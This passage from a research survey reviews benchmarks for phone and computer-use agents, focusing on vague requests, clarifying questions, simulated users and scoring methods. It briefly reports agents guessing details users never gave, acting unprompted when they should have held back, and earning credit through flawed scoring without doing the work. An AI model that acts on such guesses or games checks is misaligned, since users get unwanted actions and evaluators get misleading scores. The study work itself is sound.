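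Even with real accounts, the tasks can't always go as far as a user would want. The guidelines are partly meant to prevent final payments and messages to strangers, and the person watching can stop a run that gets too close to either. A test of ordering dinner may therefore end at the payment screen.

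## AmbiBench: vague instructions made by removing information

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AmbiBench*, a phone benchmark of 240 tasks in 25 apps, whose main categories describe how much the user leaves unsaid. They decided exactly what the user wants before writing any instruction, then removed information from the instruction but still judged the agent against the original goal. This avoids making vague tasks easy to pass because many outcomes are acceptable, as seems to have happened in AndroidDaily.

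### The same meal ordered four ways

Each task begins with a full list of requirements. The anchor set contains the ones an agent needs to recognise what kind of task the user wants. The parameter set contains the details it needs to do that task correctly. Some parameters are choices the app shows every customer, such as the drink in a meal. Others, such as ice, are in a submenu with a default already selected.

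In the running example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's (the anchor) with a medium Coke Zero and no ice (the parameters). The first two instructions in the table are condensed.

| Level | Instruction | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | "Open the McDonald's app, go to the menu, find the Filet-O-Fish meal, pick a medium Coke Zero, tap Customise, choose no ice, add the meal to the cart and pay." | Nothing; the instruction even includes the route through the app |
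| Standard | "Get me a Filet-O-Fish meal in the McDonald's app, with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, and pay for it." | The route |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." | The drink, its size and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal." | The dish, now replaced by a more general word, and the restaurant |

If *U* is the full set of requirements and *S* is the set that the instruction states, the missing information is

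*G* = *U* \ *S*

which means everything in *U* that is not in *S*. This gap is empty at the first two levels. It contains the drink and the ice at the Incomplete level, and the dish as well at the Ambiguous level. Sun and colleagues use Detailed tasks to test execution, Standard tasks to test planning, and the other two levels to test whether an agent asks for what it needs. They took the idea from a theory about how hard people find it to turn an intention into a prompt, not from a sample of requests.

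The steps do not fully match the definitions. The original Standard instruction still tells the agent to search for the meal and add it to the cart, so it keeps part of the route. An English speaker who wanted fish probably wouldn't ask for a hamburger, though the request may be more natural in Chinese, where the usual word for a burger also covers fish and chicken burgers.

The level depends on what the user wants as well as what the instruction says. "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" is incomplete only if the customer cares about a detail it leaves out, such as ice in the drink. To sort real requests into these levels, a researcher would therefore have to find out what each person had in mind.

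### Requirements collected from menus

Sun and colleagues examined user instructions in two public datasets, VoiceBench and AITW, and chose five domains: shopping, social platforms, productivity, device settings and information search. They then went through the functions of 25 popular apps and listed things a user could ask for. Some are common, such as sending a message in WeChat, while others are deep in the menus, such as WeChat's automatic translation or McDonald's prepaid gift cards. They made some tasks harder by requiring more than one app. In one, the agent must copy a song link from a music app and send it to a WeChat contact.

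AmbiBench thus takes its request topics from an inventory that starts with apps, while its clarity levels describe the form of the request. This makes scoring easier because most missing details correspond to something the agent can select on the screen. But people also leave out wishes that no app lists as an option. For example, someone ordering lunch may want something a fussy child will eat, which an inventory of the McDonald's app would not include.

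Some tasks have no full list of requirements at the start. For example, a person who asks which shops are nearby will choose one after seeing the answer. Sun and colleagues keep such tasks but fix the choice in advance. They exclude tasks in which the agent must "like" or comment on something the user hasn't yet seen, reasoning that people wouldn't let an agent express an opinion for them.

### Scoring against a hidden list

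GPT-5 plays a simulated user who has the list of requirements and answers the agent's questions about missing details. If a detail isn't on the list, the simulated user says it has no preference. If the instruction was complete, it tells the agent to decide for itself.

A group of model judges then scores the run. Requirement coverage is the average share of requirements that the agent meets, and a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all of them. For dialogue, the main measure is information gain:

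information gain = missing requirements learned through valid questions / all missing requirements

Suppose an agent receives the Incomplete request and asks only about the drink. It learns one of the two missing requirements, so its information gain is 50%. It meets two of the three requirements, so its coverage is 67%. It fails the task because the drink has ice.

AmbiBench also measures dialogue compliance, the share of questions that break none of four rules. The agent shouldn't ask for something it already knows, ask about a detail it should settle alone, demand a choice without giving options, or ask permission for a trivial step such as tapping a confirm button. The rule about details is awkward because the agent can't see the hidden list. A question about ice may be valid with one simulated customer but break the rule with another.

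Sun and colleagues also make sure that every requirement they might leave out of the instruction differs from the app's default. For example, if the app preselects ordinary Coke, the customer wants Coke Zero. An agent therefore can't pass by accepting whatever is already selected.

### What the scores show

The team tested seven agents on real phones, with a limit of 25 steps per task.

| Agent | Could it ask? | Success rate | Requirement coverage | Information gain | Dialogue compliance |
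|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy with GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | 40.4% | 48.7% | 17.7% | 73.7% |
| AutoGLM-9B | No | 35.4% | 48.3% | – | – |
| Fairy with GPT-4o and UI-TARS-7B | Yes | 29.2% | 31.6% | 6.7% | 68.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | Yes | 21.7% | 24.6% | 12.0% | 87.2% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 with GPT-4o | No | 20.4% | 33.8% | – | – |
| AppAgent with GPT-4o | No | 10.8% | 27.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 10.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 88.9% |

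AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones. Mobile-Agent-V2 also completed no Ambiguous tasks, while the better version of Fairy completed 26.2% of the Incomplete ones. The paper counts 108 tasks that require the agent to ask a question. That count and these percentages are consistent with a split of 66 Detailed, 66 Standard, 42 Incomplete and 66 Ambiguous tasks. The Incomplete level is smaller because some tasks have no parameters to remove.

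On that split, AutoGLM completed 85 tasks, 43 at the Detailed level and 42 across the Standard and Incomplete levels. Nearly all of those 42 were probably Standard tasks, since AutoGLM couldn't ask questions and the defaults were always wrong. It therefore seems to have done about as well without the route through the app (Standard) as with it (Detailed), but to have failed almost every task that was missing requirements (Incomplete).

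The smaller Incomplete group contains only tasks with parameters. These tasks probably involve more requirements than the average Standard task and may be harder even when fully described, so a fair comparison between the two levels would use the same 42 lists of requirements at both.

Sun and colleagues then repeated the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, apparently 11 of them, without letting it ask questions. Fairy failed all of them, and its requirement coverage fell from 100% to 23.8%. The researchers take this as proof that agents need interaction to handle uncertainty. But the rule against default values almost guarantees this result, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a real customer would have been content with the default.

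Even the agents that could ask questions learned little. Sun and colleagues call them "polite but lazy", because they asked few questions, though those mostly followed the rules. Sun and colleagues criticise AutoGLM for being unwilling to ask, although their test gave it no way to do so. The low figures for information gain are also hard to interpret, because the formula is undefined for the 132 tasks with nothing missing and the paper doesn't explain how those were treated. If they were counted as zero, a perfect agent would score only 45%.

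### Checks on the judges and the levels

Three experts independently labelled 100 randomly chosen runs and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Sun and colleagues then compared the model judges' labels with the experts' using the Jaccard index, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two combined. The index was 0.92 for the requirements met and 0.84 for the key steps taken. The judges also found 96% of the missing details that agents had properly obtained.

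This is much better evidence than VenusBench-Mobile offers for its judge. But it doesn't cover the four rules for questions, so the compliance scores have no reported human check. The experts also didn't measure satisfaction, although Sun and colleagues named the system the Mobile User Satisfaction Evaluator.

*AmbiBench* reports no human check of the levels and says the boundary between Incomplete and Ambiguous can be "fluid". It also doesn't test whether each removal leaves a request that needs clarifying. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did test this for office, coding and tool-use tasks, by running agents on each shortened instruction. Of 233 instructions made from one set of office tasks, 146 caused agents to fail every time, 54 gave mixed results and 15 caused no trouble. The remaining 18 had become different but valid tasks. For example, deleting the age range from a request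 for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. *AmbiBench*'s Incomplete order for a Filet-O-Fish meal is arguably also a different but valid task.

### When a vague request has a right answer

An agent that lacks a detail can infer a sensible default, look for the answer on the device, or ask the user. In AmbiBench, asking is the only dependable way to succeed, so the scores favour an assistant that checks details before acting. Some users would like that, but others would rather order lunch themselves than answer questions about the drink, the size and the ice.

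In experiments with 60 plausible requirements, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that language models often guess what a prompt leaves out, but inconsistently, and that these guesses are more likely to get worse when the model changes. An agent that guessed the right drink for a user last week may therefore guess wrong today.

*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 118 vague phone tasks in which the agent has to find the missing details in a recording of the user's earlier activity. For example, a user might say "modify the meeting time" without saying which meeting. GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of the tasks without that history and 73.7% with organised notes on it. Liu and colleagues also report a score that gives an agent half credit if it succeeds in twice as many steps as a person, because they want to reward remembering over searching every app. Asking the user which meeting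 they meant would often be quicker than remembering or searching, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can recover the answer from the history.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lets agents combine a log of the user's past behaviour with questions to a simulated user when handling a request such as "order lunch for me today". Having both didn't make the tasks easy. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on these personalised tasks, 93.8% involved poor clarification or only partial attention to the user's preferences.

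Whether an agent should ask or guess depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects. By that standard, an agent could reasonably guess which wallpaper the user wants, since it is easy to change back, but should be more careful with an order it is about to pay for.

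Unnecessary questions also burden users, and a benchmark can measure this only if it includes requests that need no question. *CLEAT* (2026) reports both how often an agent asks about vague instructions and how often it makes the right decision across vague and complete ones. Its method asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly in 83.95% of all cases. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, even though it would ask needless questions of every user whose request was already clear. AmbiBench has the complete instructions needed for this comparison, but its compliance score counts bad questions as a share of questions, not of tasks.

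Some vague requests have no right answer until the user makes a choice. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind user who asked for the cheapest sparkling water when several flavours had the same price. Nobody had told the user there was a choice, so they hadn't withheld a preference. An agent that lists the flavours has helped, whichever one the user then picks. If a benchmark designer picks a flavour in advance, the test can still show whether the agent offers the choice, but an agent that adds that flavour to the cart by chance also passes.

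### Do people leave out what the designers removed?

The main objection to AmbiBench's method is that people don't produce vague requests by deleting parts of complete ones. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 249 phone requests from older adults in China. Of these, 38% left out information, another 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", 13% used unclear references such as "this number", and 12% contained hesitations or corrections. Deleting parameters imitates only the first group well.

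Deletion can also remove things that people tend to keep. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten detailed reports of software problems and compared the results with reports that were vague to begin with. The naturally vague reports contained more error messages, code and links, along with unfinished sentences. A confused user may copy an entire error message but forget to say what they were trying to do.

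Designers can remove information more realistically by studying what people leave out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers had put to a research agent. In 176 pairs, the final version contained something new. The first version lacked limits of scope in 45% of these pairs, precise terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%, and some pairs fell into more than one group. Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from the final questions. GPT-4o was asked to tell the resulting questions from the junior researchers' own first versions, and was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

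Wen and colleagues had evidence for what to remove, although three researchers are a small sample and people might have spotted the imitations more easily than GPT-4o did. Sun and colleagues hid the drink and the ice because the app lets customers choose them, and they report no evidence that customers usually leave those details out.

The best argument for removing information is that it lets researchers trace a failure to its cause. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of 48 computer tasks by making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks agents finished was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. This difference would be very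 hard to see in a collection of natural requests, because the requests would also vary in topic and difficulty.

AM-Bench also shows a weakness in AmbiBench's scale. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints. AmbiBench's Incomplete level leaves details out, and its Ambiguous level also replaces a specific word with a general one. The two levels therefore differ in both the amount and the kind of vagueness, and either could cause a lower score at the Ambiguous level.

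Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to test agents on naturally vague reports because those have no verified complete version for comparison. One solution is to start with a real vague request and write a complete version of it. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write explicit versions of incomplete questions. Zhan and colleagues had 100 of the older adults' requests rewritten as clear commands, which raised the number that AutoGLM completed from 37 to 61. This method keeps the natural wording and provides a matched pair, but the complete version depends on a guess about what the person meant.

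The researchers in Wen's study wrote both versions themselves, so nobody had to guess. But they wrote the final version after reading an answer to the first, so they may have added things they hadn't wanted or thought of when they began.

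## AppWorld-UL and MobileWorld: dialogue with a simulated user

Testing the questions an agent asks about an incomplete request requires someone to answer them. Paying people to do this in every run would be slow and expensive, so most designers use a simulated user, as Sun and colleagues did in AmbiBench. Designers must decide what information the simulated user has, when it may reveal that information, and how it should respond to unexpected questions. These decisions can change an agent's score even when the tasks stay the same.

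### One missing email address

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest design possible. It has 201 phone tasks in 20 apps. To include shopping and workplace chat, which AndroidWorld lacks, the team runs open-source substitutes for commercial services on its own servers. In 45 of the tasks, the agent has to ask the user something to succeed.

To make such a task, an annotator writes a complete goal, such as sending the message "Hello" to kevin_zhang@example.com. The annotator then replaces the address with "Kevin" and checks that the address isn't stored anywhere on the phone, where the agent could look it up. GPT-4.1, playing the user, receives the address along with instructions to answer only from the information it has and to decline politely if a question is off topic or it has no more information to give.

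A successful run would go roughly like this. The agent reads the request, opens the email app and finds no address for Kevin in the contacts. It then uses a special action to ask the user for the address. The simulated user supplies it, and the software adds the reply to the agent's record of the run. The agent enters the address and message, then sends the email. A program checks what the app sent. If the agent had asked for help finding the "Send" button, the simulated user should have declined.

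Agents often fail by guessing missing information. In one task, the user wants the driving distance from "my hometown" to Tianjin, and an agent entered Shanghai without asking. VenusBench-Mobile's multi-round tasks don't test whether agents ask, because the user speaks up without being prompted.

Gemini-3-Pro completed 55.6% of the tasks that need only the phone's interface, slightly more than GPT-5's 54.0%, but it completed only 11 of the 45 interaction tasks, compared with GPT-5's 28. Gemini-3-Pro asked an average of 0.36 questions per interaction task, or about 16 in total, so it can't have obtained the missing fact in more than 16 of them.

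Kong and colleagues also score the questions themselves:

question quality = Σ(*s*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) / (45 + *m*)

For each interaction task, *s*ᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and *c*ᵢ is the number of questions it asked. A task without any questions counts as zero. *m* is the number of other tasks in which the agent asked something. An agent that completed all 45 interaction tasks with one question each, but asked needlessly in 15 others, would score 45/60, or 0.75. GPT-5 scored 0.40.

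### Three reasons to go back to the user

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers three reasons for an agent to contact the user, and illustrates them with a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The goal is underspecified if the user has bought several shirts, and the agent has to ask which one to return. It is infeasible if the larger size is out of stock, and the user has to choose something else. It requires confirmation if the price has gone up, and the agent should get approval before paying.

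The benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. Its agents call the apps' functions directly, without seeing a screen, so they aren't strictly computer-use agents. But the same three situations arise when an agent works by tapping and typing.

Chen and colleagues call the three situations common. They cite studies of people using AI for data analysis, writing and other work, in which agents rarely asked follow-up questions and users had trouble stepping in before errors spread. These studies are a better basis than designers' judgement alone, but they don't establish how common each situation is. The benchmark's proportions don't establish this either, because the team took 34 scenarios from the earlier benchmark AppWorld and made one version of each for every category. With three tasks per scenario, each category has 102 tasks. The remaining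 210 tasks combine two or three categories.

### How the team plants a gap

Chen and colleagues describe a task as four things:

*T* = (*I*, *S*₀, *E*, *K*)

Here *I* is the instruction, *S*₀ is the starting state of the apps, *E* is the set of tests that decide success, and *K* is what only the user knows. In an ordinary benchmark task, *K* is empty. The team starts with such a task and changes the instruction, the state or the tests so that the agent gets stuck or has to make a choice. They then put the solution in *K*.

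| Category | Request | What the agent should discover | What the simulated user can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Attach my workout note to an email | There are two workout notes | Send the one about motivation |
| Infeasible | Set an alarm for four days before my flight | That time has already passed | Make it two hours before |
| Confirmation | Buy what my brother asked for, but check with me if his payment doesn't match the price | It doesn't match | He forgot to mention a shredder |
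| Combined | Return my recent order, but check with me about anything gift-wrapped | There are several recent orders, and two gift-wrapped items | Which orders to return, and which gift to keep |

In the combined task, the simulated user deliberately gives a wrong answer. It tells the agent to return everything from the last 32 orders, although the account doesn't have that many, and corrects the number to four only if the agent points out the problem. Few other benchmarks test whether an agent notices a mistake in the reply to its question.

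Chen and colleagues write that in the confirmation category the agent should recognise when the stakes have risen, but in their published examples the instruction includes the condition for checking with the user. These tasks therefore test whether an agent remembers that condition more than whether it can tell that an action is risky.

Each change took the team about six hours to design, build and verify. For every task, they wrote a program that solves it using the answers in *K*, and ran it to confirm the task was possible. This caught combinations in which one planted gap interfered with another.

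### Between a script and free role-play

*K* is a list of questions and answers. When the agent sends a message, the simulated user (GPT-5.5 by default) first decides whether the message matches a question on the list. If it does, the simulated user gives the listed answer in natural wording. If it doesn't, the simulated user deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself.

Chen and colleagues chose this design because they saw faults in two others. In the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the user's messages are written in advance and sent at set points. This treats every agent identically, but a script that gives the shirt's colour in its third message can't answer an agent that asks about it after the first. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the user by contrast. It receives a goal in prose, steers the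 conversation and decides when to end it. If the model leaves out a requirement or stops too soon, the failure counts against the agent.

Good evidence supports the second complaint. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

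AppWorld-UL's stricter design may reduce this problem but hasn't removed it. One agent scored 39.2%, 41.8% and 44.5% with three models as the simulated user. Chen and colleagues call the variation minimal, but the range is more than half of τ-bench's, even though all three models came from OpenAI.

### Results by category

A task passes its tests only if the apps' data has changed in the right ways and no others. For the main score, the agent must also have asked every question the task requires. Extra questions don't lower the score, because the team didn't want to punish reasonable ones it hadn't thought of.

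The table gives success rates for agents that write code, which mostly did better than agents that call one function at a time. In the last two rows, the agent either didn't need to ask questions or couldn't get answers, so only the tests on the apps' data apply.

| Agent | Infeasible | Underspecified | Confirmation | Combined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 50.0% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
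| GPT-5.5 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.0% | 36.3% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5, user refuses to answer | 8.8% | 24.5% | 22.6% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5, answers given at the start | 80.4% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 78.1% |

GPT-5.5 could do most of these tasks once it had the answers, so a large part of its difficulty was in getting them. The 36-point gap somewhat overstates the harm to users, because the normal test fails an agent that attaches the right note by luck without asking, even though the user gets the right result. Without any answers, GPT-5.5 still completed about a quarter of the underspecified tasks, presumably by guessing well.

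Agents were much better at noticing obstacles than at noticing choices that needed the user's input. GPT-5.5 asked 80% of the necessary questions in infeasible tasks but only 51% in underspecified ones. An email address that doesn't exist produces an error, but an agent can attach the first workout note it finds without getting one.

VenusBench-Mobile showed the opposite pattern, with conflicts much harder than vague requests. Differences in the agents' instructions are a likely reason. AppWorld-UL's prompt includes an instruction to ask for help instead of making assumptions, and the sample message is about a Spotify library with no songs. VenusBench-Mobile's planners had no comparable guidance, although the models and tasks also differ.

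### When the answer is already on the phone

In MobileWorld and AppWorld-UL, the simulated user's reply is normally the only reliable source of the missing information. An assistant that had worked with the user for a long time would already know some of it. In *KnowU-Bench*, the agent has a log of past activity and can also ask a simulated user, who answers from a written profile that the agent can't see. The four users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother.

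The 42 general tasks are clear commands. The 86 personalised tasks are vague requests, such as an order for lunch. In the 64 proactive tasks, the user makes no request. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent may order coffee, offer to order it, or leave the user alone. If the agent offers, the simulated user accepts or refuses, and the agent should respect a refusal.

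Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 11 models, completed 94% of the easier general tasks and 71% of the harder ones, but 44% of the personalised tasks at both levels. Of its 20 failures on proactive tasks, 12 came from acting when it should have held back and four from doing nothing when it should have helped. Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, asked about twice as many questions as Claude on personalised tasks but completed fewer of those tasks.

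KnowU-Bench doesn't label which missing details are in the log and which only the user knows, so it can't show whether a particular question was necessary. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) bases its 130 iPhone tasks on that distinction. The user is a fictional person, Jordan Avery, with 3,051 recorded events across 26 imitation apps. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past bookings identify the restaurant, but only Jordan knows the time and party size.

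Ning and colleagues measure questions in two ways:

recall = details obtained that only the user knew / all details that only the user knew

precision = details obtained that only the user knew / all details requested

An agent that asked which restaurant Jordan meant and what time to book would score 50% on both, because it didn't ask for the party size and one of its two questions was about something it could have looked up.

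Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate of the seven agents. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was 44.2% and its precision 65.8%. Some agents seem to have guessed a lot. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the details it couldn't have known otherwise, yet met 39.3% of the criteria that depended on them. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap is large.

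An instruction to look for gaps and ask before starting raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, and it asked more than one question per task, up from about one every four tasks. Jordan might find so many questions tiresome, but a benchmark that rewarded only successful bookings would show only the improvement.

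### Checking the simulated user's replies

Two of the teams checked their simulated users' replies. Chen and colleagues judged four of 312 replies in AppWorld-UL to be wrong. Ning and colleagues found 86 of 89 replies acceptable, meaning each was supported by the user's information and answered exactly what the agent had asked.

These checks show that the models followed their instructions, which is necessary but doesn't guarantee that they behave like people. In one of the three replies that Ning and colleagues rejected, the agent had asked for the date, party size and restaurant, and the simulated user gave all three plus the time. Many real people would do the same, which would save them a second question.

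### What happened when people took over

The best comparisons with people come from τ-bench, where researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave the agent and tasks unchanged. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with three conversations per task, then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

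The conversations suggest why. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant typed only a name and postcode when asked for details and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. When the agent went wrong, people were also more likely to blame it, while the models tended to politely suggest something else.

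Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They picked 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, three per level, based on how many of five trial runs the agent had completed with a simulated customer. With people in the United States as customers, the agent completed the hardest tasks, which it had failed in all five runs, 30.8% of the time. It completed the tasks with a 60% success rate in the simulated runs only 39.0% of the time.

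Part of the first gap comes from how the tasks were selected, since five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible. The selection can't explain the second gap. The overall averages are close, at about 50% for the simulated customers (by design) and 45.2% for people, so they hide most of the disagreement.

A single simulated customer also can't represent everyone. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation represented the second group less accurately.

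Both studies asked people to act out someone else's request, which may have made the human scores too low. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of the failures with human users to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Some of those people may have misread their instructions, and people making their own requests are less likely to get the details wrong.

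*SWE-Together* (2026) offers evidence from programming that simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. Four people compared 156 pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a convincing simulated user can still make the agent's job easier. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one that called a delivery "perfect" although it contained none of the requested image files.

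### Which errors raise or lower a score

The direction of the error depends on what the simulated user gets wrong. Some of the effects below are inferred from how the tests work, and no experiment has measured each of them separately.

| How the simulated user differs from a person | Likely effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|
| Gives most of the details at once, in tidy sentences | Raises it, because the agent has less to ask |
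| Stays patient after mistakes and never gives up | Raises it, because the agent gets more chances |
| Finds the fault in the agent's work | Raises it, because the user does part of the job |
| Accepts unfinished work | Raises it if the user's verdict counts, but may lower it if the conversation ends before a script checks the result |
| Answers only the exact question | Lowers it, because a person might have volunteered the next detail |
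| Deflects a sensible question that the designers didn't foresee | Lowers it, because the agent then has to guess |

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer can't decide against its own goal. The simulated users in AppWorld-UL and MobileWorld can't either, and they always answer immediately. But they volunteer very little, which should make them harder to work with than τ-bench's customer, so it is unclear whether the two benchmarks' scores are too high or too low.

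Telling a model to act like a person doesn't reliably make it behave more like one. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. None of the four benchmarks with simulated phone or app users reports doing this. The study wouldn't have to be huge, since three people for each of MobileWorld's 45 interaction tasks would mean 135 conversations per agent, compared with the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected.

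## OSWorld 2.0: testing whether a category explains a failure

Under VenusBench-Mobile's capability labels, a failed task counts against every ability the task demands, including any the agent never got far enough to need. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They recorded whether each agent reached a given difficulty and whether that difficulty caused it to fail.

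The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. Yuan and colleagues started by collecting whole pieces of work, such as claiming travel expenses, rather than by listing apps or user needs. They tagged each piece of work with the difficulties it contains.

### Scores since June 2026

The newest results come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives that model 89.3% on the offline tasks of an updated version, OSWorld 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. These scores give partial credit for the finished parts of a task. Epoch AI charts a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. An OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints on average. By the stricter measure, the highest result on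 the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* is 44.3%.

| Agent | Version or source of the result | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | – | 89.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 release, modified by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% |
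| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 release | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. According to Steel, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and some companies report results for the offline tasks only. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, also lists a second result for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, in which it completed only 31.4% of tasks. Still, the best completion rate has roughly doubled since June, when Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% at about $72 per task. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the original benchmark.

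Yuan and colleagues studied why three older agents (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3) failed. Their findings are therefore more useful as a test of the method than as a description of today's agents.

### Four ways of finding tasks

A small group of annotators trained by the team wrote about 90% of the tasks. They taught themselves each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software, though the paper calls their work "expert-style annotation". They drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own work. A second annotator checked every draft for feasibility, ambiguous scoring criteria and overlap with other tasks.

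Interviews with practitioners produced good candidates but cost too much to use widely. The team also didn't ask the practitioners to try or review the finished tasks, so no practitioner confirmed that the tasks still resembled their work.

Questionnaires were quick to distribute and asked people to describe a task, supply its files and specify the result. Few answers became tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details afterwards. This may be partly because Yuan and colleagues wanted long tasks whose steps depend on one another, which would rule out a truthful answer such as renaming files every afternoon. MVISU-Bench's questionnaire was easier to use because it asked only what people expected from an agent, and GPT-4o then wrote most of the requests.

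Yuan and colleagues also had a language model propose tasks. It produced many, but the files were often unrealistic and the steps barely related. Some designs also overlooked other valid solutions, which let agents earn credit without doing the work. The team used the proposals only as a source of ideas. Short phone requests like MVISU-Bench's are probably easier for a model to invent, since they don't need a consistent set of emails, bank records and documents.

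Annotators drew on their own work, so the tasks partly reflect who they were. All the project's leaders and core contributors belonged to a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. The imitation websites include a university reimbursement portal, a conference reviewing system, a course planner and a ranking of computer science departments. Research and education, together with creative production, make up over 40% of the tasks.

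### Three rounds of checks

The team first had a coding agent write unit tests to check whether the scoring worked for the expected solutions. Two people then independently completed each task and judged whether the instruction was clear enough and whether the checkpoints covered the main work. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, which revealed solutions the designers hadn't foreseen. The team revised a task after any disagreement and removed those that remained ambiguous or infeasible.

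These checks covered scoring that was too generous or too harsh. If a user wants the shortest walking route but the script checks only the stops, an agent can pass with a driving route. A rigid script may also reject good work because of harmless formatting. Model judges decide about 11.5% of the total score. In a test on 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge used for the main results, agreed with people on 98.5% of checkpoints.

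Some problems may remain. In a separate analysis of agents' behaviour, GPT-5.5 flagged 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 46 of its own for a possible mismatch between the state of the task and what the scoring system recorded. The flag also covers problems with the test environment, such as expired sessions and missing files. People verified GPT-5.5's labels. If the flags are right, the test setup caused some of the lost marks, rather than any weakness in the agent.

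### Ten overlapping difficulties

Yuan and colleagues call their tags "challenge phenomena". A task can have several, so the shares add up to well over 100%.

| Phenomenon | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
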